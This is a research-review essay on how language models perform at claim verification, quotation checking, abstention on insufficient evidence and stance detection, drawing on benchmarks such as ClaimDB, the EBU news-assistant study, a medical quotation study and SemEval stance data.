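Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, give a reason to doubt that an analyst can avoid the question by choosing a model that scores well on fact-checking benchmarks. They had GPT-4o mini write out its reasoning on 30,400 examples from nine fact-checking datasets and kept the 24,100 traces that ended in the right verdict. After reading 1,000 of these, they sorted the reasoning into six types.

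Direct matching, in which the model finds a passage that states or contradicts the claim, was by far the most common kind of reasoning. Combining information from several sentences was much rarer overall, and checking a claim step by step made up at most about 0.9% of cases in any dataset. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that high scores mostly reflect an ability to find the relevant text and compare it with the claim.

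The datasets vary. About half of the cases in AggreFact-CNN need information from several places, and in FactCheck-GPT the model noted that evidence was missing in more than 70% of cases. The method also favours direct matching, because Rao and Callison-Burch dropped the 21% of examples on which GPT-4o mini disagreed with the official verdict, and these probably included many that needed more inference. The paper counts 27,988 instances of direct matching in 24,100 traces, so the exact share of traces that used it can't be determined.

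One of their examples does need an inference. The claim is that reviewers have praised a restaurant's fresh, high-quality ingredients. One review mentions shrimp that "you could really sink your teeth into", and the model takes this to suggest that the shrimp was fresh and good. The reviewer may only have meant that it was large. The inference matches the official verdict, so a model can be marked correct here for attributing an opinion that the reviewer never quite expressed.

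These findings also cast doubt on whether RECV compares abduction with deduction. Many of its "deductive" pairs seem to need little more than matching the claim to the evidence. In one, the evidence is that schools went into lockdown and that a French town asked residents to stay inside, and the annotators' conclusion is that the town was "like a warzone". That doesn't follow with certainty, so it isn't strict deduction, but the evidence closely resembles the rest of the claim. RECV may therefore show that going beyond a text is harder for models than comparing a claim with it. This differs slightly from the finding RECV reports and is closer to the analyst's problem.

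### Models that rarely abstain and models that abstain too often

RECV didn't allow the answer "there isn't enough information". In *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026), it is the right answer for a third of the test claims. The evidence for each claim is a database with 4.6 million records on average, far too many for a model to read, so the model writes up to 20 SQL queries and then decides whether the data support the claim, contradict it or don't settle it.

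The claims that the data don't settle are matters of opinion, concern what would have happened in different circumstances, or concern things the database doesn't cover, such as whether most families in a Californian town choose homeschooling when the data cover only school enrolment. GPT-5 wrote the claims, and three models from other companies checked them.

The table gives the share of each kind of claim that a model judged correctly, for seven of the 30 models.

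| Model | Supported | Contradicted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75.4% | 95.2% | 77.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.6% | 95.2% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.9% | 93.4% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 68.8% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.7% | 65.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 16.5% | 12.4% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.0% | 4.8% | 98.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a definite verdict on almost a third of the claims that the data couldn't settle. It was right 98.3% of the time when it abstained, and it should have abstained more often. Qwen3 1.7B abstained on nearly every claim, so its 98.2% in the last column is misleading without the other two columns.

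Theologitis and colleagues describe this as a difference between proprietary models, which avoid abstaining, and open models, which abstain too often. The table fits that description only loosely, since GPT-4.1 nano is proprietary and abstained far too often, while gpt-oss-20b is open and fairly balanced. All the models are small or inexpensive, and most are from 2025, so the strongest current models may do better.

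ClaimDB mainly tests whether a model can query data correctly, which involves very little abduction, so trouble with abstaining is not limited to abductive tasks. A model can discover that a database has no column for homeschooling, but Firm A's case is harder in that its file is full of relevant evidence that still doesn't settle the firm's position.

### Proposed causes

Researchers have offered several explanations for poor abduction, and some of them conflict. Abe and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more examples of deduction than of abduction. *Towards LogiGLUE* attributes its opposite result to the vast amount of text that models learn from, which supposedly makes them good at inferring likely causes. Neither study examined training data. Abe and colleagues also note that ordinary writing is full of explanations, so models may instead be struggling with the unfamiliar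 form of the syllogisms.

Two narrower causes are better supported. One is that models slip into deduction, as GPT-4 did when it gave conclusions that followed from the premises but explained nothing. The other is negative wording. When the rule or observation contained "no" or "not", GPT-4 chose the negative answer in 67.9% of the abduction questions, although that answer was correct in only 16.7%. Replacing the word "hypothesis" with "reason" made little difference, so the models were probably not just misreading that term.

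Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues blame models' reluctance to give a verdict on incomplete evidence, which they attribute to the way companies train models to behave. They also found that models' rationales made firm assertions where the evidence called for hedging. Together, these tendencies could produce the errors on CLIMATE-FEVER. A model that writes "the evidence does not support this" about Pluto, rather than "the evidence supports this only weakly", can easily go on to answer "refutes". Nobody has tested this directly, but one could add a third answer to RECV and count how many of the wrong answers change to it.

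### Whether models only appear to abduce

A more radical explanation is that language models don't perform abduction at all, as Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*. On their account, a language model is trained to predict the next token in text, much of which records people's explanations. The model therefore learns what explanations usually look like and which causes people usually give for which effects. When it answers a question, it produces a likely continuation of the text without testing the explanation against the world, so the answer looks like abduction but involves no abductive inference.

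Floridi and colleagues give the example of a car that won't start on a cold morning. A model might mention a weak battery and thick engine oil, then conclude that the battery is the likelier cause. They argue that the model is repeating a familiar explanation in a familiar form, although it appears to be generating hypotheses and selecting the best. They expect it to do worse when the true cause is unusual. They also expect "over-abduction", in which a model offers an explanation when a person would say that more information is needed.

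They consider the objection that models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tests. They reply that a model may have seen many similar problems, and that small changes to a puzzle can make the model fail. Much of their evidence comes from GPT-3 and GPT-4. They also concede that models can recombine what they have learned in new ways and hold much common-sense knowledge about causes, but they prefer to call the result statistical inference.

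The best reply is that "predicting the next token" describes the task a model trains on and the form of its output, but not the computation in between. Suppose a new detective story ends with the words "and the murderer was". To predict the next word reliably, a system would have to work out who did it, and weighing the suspects against the clues is one way to do that. Experiments are needed to tell whether a given model does this. InAbHyD helps because its made-up worlds rule out memorised facts. Arthur's finding that models write more about the stories that people find harder is weaker evidence in the same direction.

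Floridi and colleagues also concede that a Bayesian network, a program that calculates probabilities from a diagram of causes and effects, effectively performs inference to the best explanation when it finds the most likely cause of a patient's symptoms. The program has no understanding of illness and no contact with the patient. If it can still infer the best explanation, a lack of understanding can't be what disqualifies a language model. They could answer that a Bayesian network represents its hypotheses explicitly, while a language model only produces probable words. But that assumes language models don't represent hypotheses internally, which is the point in dispute.

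Over-abduction doesn't follow from token prediction either. GPT-4o mini and Qwen3 1.7B both generate text one token at a time, but in ClaimDB one almost never abstained when it should have and the other nearly always abstained. The difference must come from something else, such as their size or training, which developers can change.

Evidence about how models compute their answers would settle whether abduction is harder for them than deduction. Salimi and colleagues report in their survey that researchers still don't know how a model represents competing hypotheses internally, or which of its mechanisms distinguish abduction from deduction.

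## What checking a verbatim quotation settles

A program can determine whether the newspaper printed the words "A licence would cost a company our size a great deal", but not whether Firm A opposes the licensing law.

Researchers have paid less attention to quotations than to citations, which usually point to a whole document or paragraph. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on language models that give evidence for what they write, based on a search that ended in February 2025. Of these papers, 75% dealt with citing sources and 13% with quoting them.

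### The check, step by step

A verbatim check starts from a quotation and the name of its source.

1. Obtain the text of the source and save a dated copy.
2. Normalise the quotation and the source in the same way. Put everything in lower case, reduce each run of spaces and line breaks to one space, and replace curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones.
3. If the quotation has no ellipsis, search the source for it as a single string.
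4. If it has an ellipsis, split it there and search for the pieces in order.
5. Return the location of each match, or report that there is none.

The matching rules come from *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well language models back up medical claims with quotations.

If the newspaper breaks the chief executive's sentence across two lines and a model quotes it on one, normalisation removes the difference and the search succeeds. The search fails if the model writes "a fortune" instead of "a great deal", and nobody has to decide whether the two phrases mean the same thing.

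Without normalisation, the check would reject many good quotations. In the medical study, 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passed, but only 44.8% matched the source character for character. A programmer has to decide how much to normalise, but does so only once, before seeing any quotations. Deleting all punctuation would go too far, because "No, licences are necessary" would then match "No licences are necessary".

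Ellipses are a bigger problem. Suppose Firm A writes "Our company does not support the law" and a model quotes this as "Our company does … support the law". Both pieces appear in the source in the right order, so the quotation passes even though it reverses the meaning. The rules used by Zhang and colleagues also ignore any piece shorter than ten characters, as long as at least two longer pieces remain. So if the source were "Our company has always supported a licence", the quotation "Our company has … never … supported a licence" would pass, although the source doesn't contain the word "never".

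The simplest remedy is for a person to read every shortened quotation in context. This shouldn't take long, since for 13 of the 14 models in the medical study, at most 2.1% of quotations passed only because of the rule for ellipses.

### Misquotations in news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) shows how often AI systems misquote in practice. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, carried out the study with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of them.

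Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. The figure was 4% for Copilot and 20% for Gemini. These are percentages of answers, not of individual quotations. The figure also ranged from 2% to 25% between broadcasters, perhaps partly because some journalists graded more strictly than others.

Some assistants altered real quotations. During a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, the union leader Sharon Graham said her members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts of up to £8,000". Perplexity quoted her as saying they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000". Someone comparing the meanings might accept this, but a string search would find no match. The difference also matters to anyone studying her attitude, because "savage" is angrier than "drastic".

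In another case, the change affected the meaning. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity changed this to "remain unmet", which turns a statement of principle into a finding about Türkiye.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) distinguishes altered quotations from fabricated ones, where nobody said anything of the kind. An exact string search finds neither, so it can't show which kind a quotation is. To check, an analyst can search for a few distinctive words from it, such as "£8,000", and read the results.

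Newer models have since replaced the ones behind these assistants, and models can quote far more accurately when given the source text. In the medical study, every model received the text it had to quote, and 100.0% (rounded to the nearest tenth of a percent) of the quotations from both Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed the check. This result doesn't show how often they misquote when they have to find their own sources.

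The news study doesn't appear to have been repeated since. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a newer test of chatbots by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found that they were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources, but quotation accuracy isn't one of its five criteria.

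### Where the check breaks down

Checking a quotation requires access to its source. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all gave the broadcasters links to pages that didn't exist, and some real sources were behind paywalls. A program that can't open a page should report "source unavailable" rather than "quotation not found", since the quotation may be accurate. A newspaper may also edit an article after a model has read it, so it is worth saving a dated copy.

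Quotations from speech pose a different problem, because the program can only search a transcript, which may not match what was said. Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France segment as saying "ce n'est pas un coucou nazi" ("it's not a Nazi hello"), but the broadcaster's own transcript has "c'était pas" ("it wasn't"). Gemini's quotation is wrong because it changes the tense. But spoken French often drops the "n'", and another transcriber might have tidied the phrase to "ce n'était pas". The program would then reject an exact quotation of the speaker's words.

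The check can also pass a misquotation if it searches news reports. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as describing a "stupid trade war". He had said "It's a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets reported that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war. If the program deleted quotation marks when normalising the text, it would find ChatGPT's phrase in those reports and pass it.

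A translated quotation won't match the original text, so a program checking the quotation has to search for the original wording. Gemini said in German that people describe Hungary's Viktor Orbán as "Brückenkopf Putins in der EU" ("Putin's bridgehead in the EU"). Searching a German article for the English words would find nothing, though in this case the German phrase wasn't in the source either. If a model gives only its translation, someone has to find the original wording first, and deciding whether the translation is fair takes judgement.

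Even an exact match doesn't show who was speaking. Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, called a minerals deal "balanced and fair". ChatGPT attributed the words to President Volodymyr Zelensky, although the article it cited named the right person. A string search would still find the words in that article. The check should therefore return their location, so that a person can read the surrounding sentence and see who said them.

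### Opinions without quotation marks

When a model paraphrases someone's opinion, there is no verbatim quotation to check. The journalists found significant problems with distinguishing opinion from fact in 6% of answers. That category includes opinions presented as facts and opinions attributed to the wrong person or organisation, and the study doesn't give separate figures for the two.

Several assistants attributed views to news outlets that had only reported them. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics, but SVT had only reported what others thought of him. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to forest fires, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. An analyst's model would make the same mistake if it attributed the trade association's campaign to Firm A.

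An answer from Perplexity is even closer to Firm A's case. Asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing on the subject from a Georgian broadcaster and concluded that, "according to" the broadcaster, he hadn't. A model could likewise mistake Firm A's silence about the law for a position on it.

A comparison with a similar BBC test from December 2024 suggests that such errors were becoming less common. The share of answers with significant problems distinguishing opinion from fact fell from 12% in that test to 3% in the BBC's part of the later research. However, the two rounds used different versions of some assistants, and the second included only 237 BBC answers.

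### Genuine quotations that prove too little

An accurate quotation may support only part of the claim it accompanies. Suppose a model writes "A licence would cost Firm A a great deal and force it to cut jobs" and attaches the chief executive's sentence. The quotation is genuine but doesn't mention jobs. Checking support therefore means checking whether the passage establishes each part of the claim. This is easy when the passage states the whole claim outright, as in most of the fact-checking examples that Rao and Callison-Burch studied, but otherwise it takes judgement.

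Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 222 questions based on four American medical guidelines, covering heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Fourteen models received the same guideline sections and answered in two or three sentences, with a short quotation after each claim. A program checked whether the quotations were verbatim. DeepSeek V4 Flash separately judged whether they supported every point of the claim. It was given only the question, the claim and its quotations.

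The table gives results for seven of the models as shares of all the claims each made. The last column adds claims for which a second search found the missing evidence.

| Model | Has a verbatim quotation | Fully supported by its quotations | Fully supported after a second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
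| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equal in the first column, but GPT-5.4 fully supported twice as many of its claims. A verbatim check alone would not have shown this difference.

In most of Opus 5's failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. Opus 5 attached verbatim quotations to 645 claims. The judge found 244 of them fully supported, 399 partly supported and two unsupported. In one partly supported claim, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy. The quotation covered the aspirin and the dose but not the week.

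Unsupported additions like this account for 347 of the 401 failures. In another 40, Opus 5 overstated the strength of a recommendation, for example by changing "should" to "must". This rarer mistake could do more harm in a judgement about a position, where "has concerns about the law" could become "opposes the law".

The 37.1% figure probably understates Opus 5's performance. Two further runs gave 43.4% and 43.2%. The prompt also asked for a short quotation. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, the score rose to 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4.

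Opus 5 also wrote longer claims, which are harder to fully support with a quotation. If it had written short, medium and long claims in the same proportions as GPT-5.4 but kept its own success rate for each length, it would have fully supported about 45% of the claims that had a verbatim quotation, rather than 38%. GPT-5.4 fully supported 77%, so length explains only about 7 of the 39 points between them.

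In the second search, DeepSeek V4 Flash looked in the guideline sections for the evidence missing from partly supported claims. It found a passage for 316 of the 345 Opus 5 claims it tried, which raised the total from 37.1% to 85.1%. Opus 5 had therefore based most of its claims on the text it read but quoted too little of it. The 85.1% may be somewhat too high, because Zhang and colleagues describe checking that the new passages were verbatim but don't describe checking that they supported the claims.

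These results measure how well the guidelines support a claim. They don't measure abduction or how well a model infers positions, because the guidelines state their recommendations outright and the researchers designed the questions so that the guidelines would answer them. A fully supported claim can still be false, since a guideline can be out of date.

### Judges that disagree

Two of the medical study's authors judged the same 70 claims and their quotations by hand, and disagreed about six of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with one author on 91.4% of the claims and with the other on 88.6%, about as often as they agreed with each other. Grok 4.3 was stricter than DeepSeek V4 Flash, rating 29.6% of Opus 5's claims with verbatim quotations as fully supported, compared with 37.8%.

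Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, studied such disagreements on a larger scale. They began with a long report on 25 topics and introduced errors into about 60% of its claims. This gave them 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page. Six language models judged whether each page was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim. The models disagreed about relevance for 263 pairs (42%) and about factual support for 115 (18%).

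The language models couldn't disagree about whether the links worked, because they never judged them. A program requested each page and recorded whether the server returned it. Like a string search, this check gives a single answer, but it doesn't show whether the page is useful as evidence. The program found that 98.4% of the links worked, but only 18.4% of the claims passed in the final labels for factual support, which a human reviewer had checked. Errors the researchers added deliberately account for most of the unsupported claims, though probably not all, since they edited only about 60% of the claims.

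Judges disagreed about relevance partly because the instructions combined two criteria, being on the same topic and providing supporting information. For example, one claim was that a Taylor series, a way of approximating a mathematical function, is a finite sum, but the cited textbook defines it as an infinite sum. The book is on the right topic but contradicts the claim, so a judge could reasonably answer either way.

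Leung and colleagues then compared eight models' judgments with the final labels. The models caught most of the deliberate errors, from about 86% of the subtlest kinds to nearly all of the most obvious. Claims credited to the wrong person or organisation were among the hardest to catch, which is a problem for anyone using models to check positions. The models also wrongly rejected between 18.3% and 47.0% of the claims that their sources supported.

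Three of the eight judges approved more claims than the final labels did, so they must have accepted more bad citations than they rejected good ones. Leung and colleagues' conclusion that the main problem with factual support is overly strict judges therefore can't be true of all eight. Price was no guide to accuracy, even though the most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest. Before relying on a model for support checks, an analyst should test it on citations that a person has already read to see which kind of mistake it makes more often.

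## Inferring a stance from a text that does not state it

No source in Firm A's file establishes that the firm opposes the law, so a strict support check will reject all of them. Stance detection is the less demanding task of working out from a text whether its author is for a target, against it, or neither. The target may be a person, a product, a policy or a claim, and the text doesn't have to mention it. An analyst can therefore ask what stance the chief executive takes towards the licensing law in a sentence that mentions only the cost of a licence. The answer describes only that sentence, and the firm's position may depend on many texts.

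### Why tone is not enough

Sentiment analysis, an older task, classifies the language of a text as positive or negative. "The politicians attacking this law should be ashamed" is negative in tone but favours the law. Stance also depends on how the target is worded. A tweet in favour of legalising abortion is against the pro-life movement, although its tone is the same for both targets.

In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) measured how well sentiment alone predicts stance, using 4,163 tweets that people had labelled for both. The researchers imagined a system that was given every sentiment label and, for each target, treated positive tweets as favourable and negative ones as hostile, or the reverse, whichever scored better.

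They scored each label with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of texts that correctly received the label, FP the number that wrongly received it, and FN the number that should have received it but didn't. The final score is the average F1 for "favour" and "against". The imagined system scored 57.2 out of 100, below the 65.2 for always giving the most common stance on each target. When the researchers scored each target separately and averaged the results, the system scored 53.1, compared with 40.1 for always giving the most common stance. Sentiment is therefore useful evidence about stance, but even a system given the correct sentiment of every text would get many stances wrong.

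### How annotators used related people and issues

*SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016) describes a competition that used 4,870 English tweets about six targets, including Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and the legalisation of abortion. The researchers found the tweets by searching for hashtags such as #HillNo, then deleted those hashtags so that they wouldn't reveal the stance.

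At least eight people read each tweet and judged whether the tweeter supported, opposed or was neutral toward a target, or whether the tweet gave no clue. The instructions let them infer a stance in several indirect ways. For example, they could infer opposition to a target from praise for its rival or criticism of its ally.

One tweet reads "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup." Trump was in the same lineup, so the author is probably against him. Another reads "Benghazi must be answered for #Jeb16" and originally ended with #HillNo. To infer its stance on Clinton without that last hashtag, a reader has to know that her critics blamed her for the deadly 2012 attack in Benghazi and that Bush wanted to run against her party. This is a small abductive inference, because opposition to Clinton would explain why the author mentioned both Benghazi and Bush.

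About 30% of the Clinton tweets and 65% of the abortion tweets did not name the target. The winning system scored 72.5 on tweets with an opinion about the target and 44.5 on tweets with an opinion about something else.

Mohammad and colleagues let annotators record a stance when they couldn't infer the tweeter's own view but the tweet echoed somebody else's, for instance in a quotation or a news story. This is risky because a post in which Firm A merely quoted its association's objections could count as opposition to the law, which would be over-attribution.

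The researchers also merged "neutral" with "no clue", because annotators chose "neutral" for fewer than 1% of tweets. "Hillary Clinton has some strengths and some weaknesses" therefore gets the same label as a tweet with no clue to the writer's view of her. For Firm A, the analyst couldn't tell from that label whether the firm was undecided or the text was uninformative.

Annotators agreed with the majority label 73.1% of the time on average. The researchers kept only tweets on which at least 60% of annotators agreed, which removed 28% of the tweets and raised average agreement to 81.9%. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the tweets that people found hardest to judge.

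### An index of how much a reader must infer

In *SICI*, Niu and Zhang (2026) rate how much inference a text requires using their Stance Inference Complexity Index, which combines seven scores, each from 0 to 4. The last column of the table gives invented scores for the chief executive's sentence, with the licensing law as the target.

| Dimension | What raises the score | Chief executive's sentence |
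|---|---|---|
| Target visibility | The text doesn't name the target | 4 |
| Scope alignment | The text is mainly about something else | 3 |
| Pragmatic implicitness | The author hints or uses irony | 3 |
| Knowledge requirement | The reader needs background knowledge | 2 |
| Context dependency | The reader needs the surrounding conversation | 1 |
| Label ambiguity | More than one label is defensible | 2 |
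| Polarity–stance gap | The tone doesn't match the stance | 1 |

The index is

SICI = 0.65 × (mean score / 4) + 0.35 × (highest score / 4).

The seven scores add up to 16, so their mean is about 2.29. The index is then 0.65 × 0.571 + 0.35 × 1, or about 0.72. Niu and Zhang place boundaries at 0.45 and 0.70, so the sentence falls in the most indirect group.

The second term is there because one missing link can defeat the whole inference. A text with one score of 4 and six zeros gets 0.44, while a text with four scores of 1 and three zeros gets only 0.18, even though both total 4.

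The table below shows how GPT-4o-mini did on SemEval tweets. The "none" and "against" columns show how often it gave each answer, right or wrong.

| SICI | Accuracy | Answered "none" | Answered "against" | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 87.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 24 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 85.8% | 1.2% | 61.1% | 599 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 71.5% | 1.9% | 61.4% | 158 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 57.2% | 16.8% | 70.0% | 250 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 52.2% | 29.4% | 66.8% | 337 |
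| 0.7–0.8 | 38.3% | 54.5% | 43.4% | 235 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 37.5% | 75.0% | 23.4% | 64 |

Accuracy fell from 85.8% on nearly explicit texts to 37.5% on the most indirect ones. It dropped to 42.3% in the 0.4–0.5 range and partly recovered before falling again.

The kind of error changed as well. Niu and Zhang conclude that the model over-attributes stances on easier texts, especially opposition, and abstains too much on the most indirect ones. The claim about over-attribution needs qualifying, because about 57% of the tweets in the SemEval test set really are against their target, so answering "against" 61% of the time is only a slight bias. The excess is clearer between 0.3 and 0.4, where the model gave that answer 81.4% of the time. Some of those errors will also be favourable tweets misread as hostile, rather than tweets with no stance. The evidence for excessive abstention is more direct. The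 model answered "none" for 68 of 87 highly indirect tweets that annotators had labelled "against".

GPT-4o did much better on texts with indirectness between 0.4 and 0.5, with an accuracy of 70.3%. But on very indirect texts (0.7 to 0.8), it abstained more often than GPT-4o-mini, answering "none" 84.3% of the time compared with 54.5%.

### How far to trust the index

All four models in the study (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3) are old. GPT-4o-mini was also used to produce the index scores, which rate the difficulty of the texts it was tested on. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 rescored 200 texts and largely agreed with it, with a reliability of 0.771 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But no people checked the scores, and all three models could make the same mistakes.

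The index describes groups of texts much better than it predicts single answers. Across texts that had a stance, the index correlated at −0.24 with whether the model was right, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. One of the seven dimensions measures whether the official label is open to dispute, so some of the low accuracy at the top of the scale may reflect doubtful labels rather than poor inference.

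The percentages in the table are less certain than the trend. Its bands contain 1,667 texts, but Niu and Zhang describe a test set of 1,249. In a separate analysis of 187 tweets above 0.70, accuracy was 58.3% rather than about 38%.

### Texts that imply a stance and texts that contain too little

A high score can mean that a text implies a stance indirectly, as the Benghazi tweet does, or that it contains no stance. The sentence "The legislature will vote on the licensing law on Tuesday" contains none, because supporters and opponents are about equally likely to write it.

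Niu and Zhang compared SemEval with VAST, a dataset that covers many more targets. They looked at texts with the maximum score of 4 for both target visibility and scope alignment, which means the texts don't name the target and are mainly about something else. On SemEval, the model labeled 85.8% of these texts "none", but annotators gave that label to only 50.2%. On VAST, the model labeled 95.5% "none", and annotators gave that label to 96.6%. The model chose "none" for most of these texts in both datasets, but this was usually right on VAST and often wrong on SemEval.

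Part of this difference may come from how SemEval was built. It selected many of its tweets by partisan hashtags and asked annotators which stance was most likely. Annotators following those instructions will sometimes infer a stance where a cautious reader would abstain. A model that disagrees with them may have missed a hint, or it may require stronger evidence before assigning a stance.

The chief executive's sentence falls between the two kinds because it is slight evidence against enthusiastic support but doesn't show whether the firm is opposed or only wants a lower fee.

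### Trading one error for the other

Niu and Zhang tried to improve the answers on the 187 most indirect SemEval tweets. Their count of 15 methods includes the plain prompt used as the baseline and one method spoiled by a formatting error. The table gives some of the remaining results.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 58.3% |
| Majority vote over repeated answers | 58.3% |
| Adding Wikipedia text | 57.8% |
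| Breaking the target into parts | 55.1% |
| Having the model review its own answer | 50.8% |
| Adding worked examples | 47.1% |
| Debate between several agents | 47.1% |
| "Cultural-camp" debate | 31.0% |

None of the methods beat the plain prompt. With 187 tweets, each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The baseline was already low. About half of these tweets had the label "none", so a program that always answered "none" would have scored about 51%.

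Several methods mainly changed which answer the model preferred. When prompted to infer indirect stances, the model answered "none" for 77.6% of the texts, although that was right for only 56%. When prompted to clarify whether the text was about the target, it answered "none" 92.2% of the time, when 45.5% would have been right. The cultural-camp debate instead produced too many "favour" answers, 105 when only five tweets had that label.

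Accuracy can hide such a change. Suppose that 50 texts imply opposition and 50 contain too little to judge. With one prompt, a model answers "against" for 40 of the first group and 30 of the second, and abstains on the rest. With a more cautious prompt, it answers "against" for 20 and 10. Both prompts give 60% accuracy, but the first causes 30 over-attributions and 10 mistaken abstentions, while the second causes 10 over-attributions and 30 mistaken abstentions. An analyst who fears publishing a false claim about Firm A should prefer the second prompt.

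Changing a model's preference for one label can raise its overall score. When Niu and Zhang applied specialised prompts to the 27% of texts that seemed to need them, the average F1 over all three labels rose from 0.592 to 0.630 on 2,899 texts. They attribute such gains to correcting the model's general tendency to answer "against", but the same prompts didn't help with the most indirect texts.

### What 2026 models get wrong

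Models from 2026 do much better overall, but they still have trouble recognising when a text has no stance. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi et al., 2026) reports on a competition with Arabic tweets about targets that the training data didn't cover. The first track used tweets about women driving, and the second used tweets about electric cars and a change to the school year. The winner of the first track combined answers from GPT-5.6 and other models, and its average F1 for "favour" and "against" was 0.899. The winner of the second used Gemma 4 with smaller models and scored 0.940 on the same measure. The best baseline, the older Qwen 2.5 72B, scored 0.737 on the first track and 0.748 on the second.

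The stance in many of the tweets had to be inferred. People who opposed electric cars wrote about unstable power grids or the price of a new battery without mentioning electric cars, much as Firm A's chief executive complains about a fee without mentioning the law.

The most widespread error was to find a stance in neutral posts such as news headlines. The competition also published the average F1 over all three labels, which makes it possible to work out the F1 for "none":

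F1 for "none" = 3 × (three-label average) − 2 × (two-label average).

This is about 0.20 (3 × 0.6646 − 2 × 0.8994) for the winner on women driving and about 0.76 for the winner on the other two targets. The 0.20 figure is very uncertain because only about 34 of the tweets on women driving had no stance.

Albalawi and colleagues partly blame the official score for this error because it leaves out "none". Wrongly finding a stance still lowers the score, but the penalty is small. F1 for "against" equals 2TP divided by the number of "against" answers plus the number of texts that are really against. Suppose a system changes one answer from "none" to "against", and this is right with probability p. The numerator rises by 2p on average and the denominator rises by 1. The score therefore improves when

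2p > F1, or p > F1/2.

A system with an F1 of 0.90 raises its score by guessing "against" whenever that guess has more than a 45% chance of being right. An analyst who won't publish a claim about Firm A unless it is 95% likely to be true needs a far more cautious system than the one that wins this competition.

The winning scores may be somewhat higher than an analyst could expect in practice. The winner on the topic of women driving used leaderboard scores to work out what kinds of mistakes it was making, then adjusted its answers, which an analyst without a leaderboard could not do.

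Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, found a similar weakness in conversations. They tested GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, two cheaper language models and the decision system Jev on 2,584 messages from Chinese conversations. GPT-5.6 was right 74.7% of the time. It confused "favour" with "against" only 35 times, but made 620 errors involving the neutral label. For Claude Sonnet 5, the counts were 101 and 609.

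Those counts combine over-attributions with mistaken abstentions, but the published scores allow a rough separation. They imply that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash correctly labelled about 742 messages as neutral, so the test must contain at least that many neutral messages. GPT-5.6 correctly labelled only about 440, so it must have attributed a stance to at least 300 neutral messages, which account for about half or more of its 620 errors. Over-attribution remains a serious problem in this newer model, at least under these conditions. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning and gave GPT-5.6 up to 100 messages at a time, which may have lowered its score.

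Jev had a different weakness. It almost matched GPT-5.6 on VAST's single texts, at about a fiftieth of the cost, but in the conversations it confused "favour" with "against" 373 times. A reply such as "Exactly" can express either stance, depending on the message before it. The gap between Jev and GPT-5.6 didn't grow steadily with the length of the conversation, so length alone doesn't explain it.

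### Explicit and implicit targets

In all these tests, the researchers gave the model the target. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild*, had models find the targets as well. They built a dataset of 70,931 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and trained two small models on it. DeepSeek-V3 then sorted the targets in the test posts into explicit ones, which the text mentions, and implicit ones, which a reader has to work out.

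| Trained model | Finding targets: explicit | Finding targets: implicit | Stance F1: explicit | Stance F1: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.2% | 52.3% | 70.9% | 63.5% |
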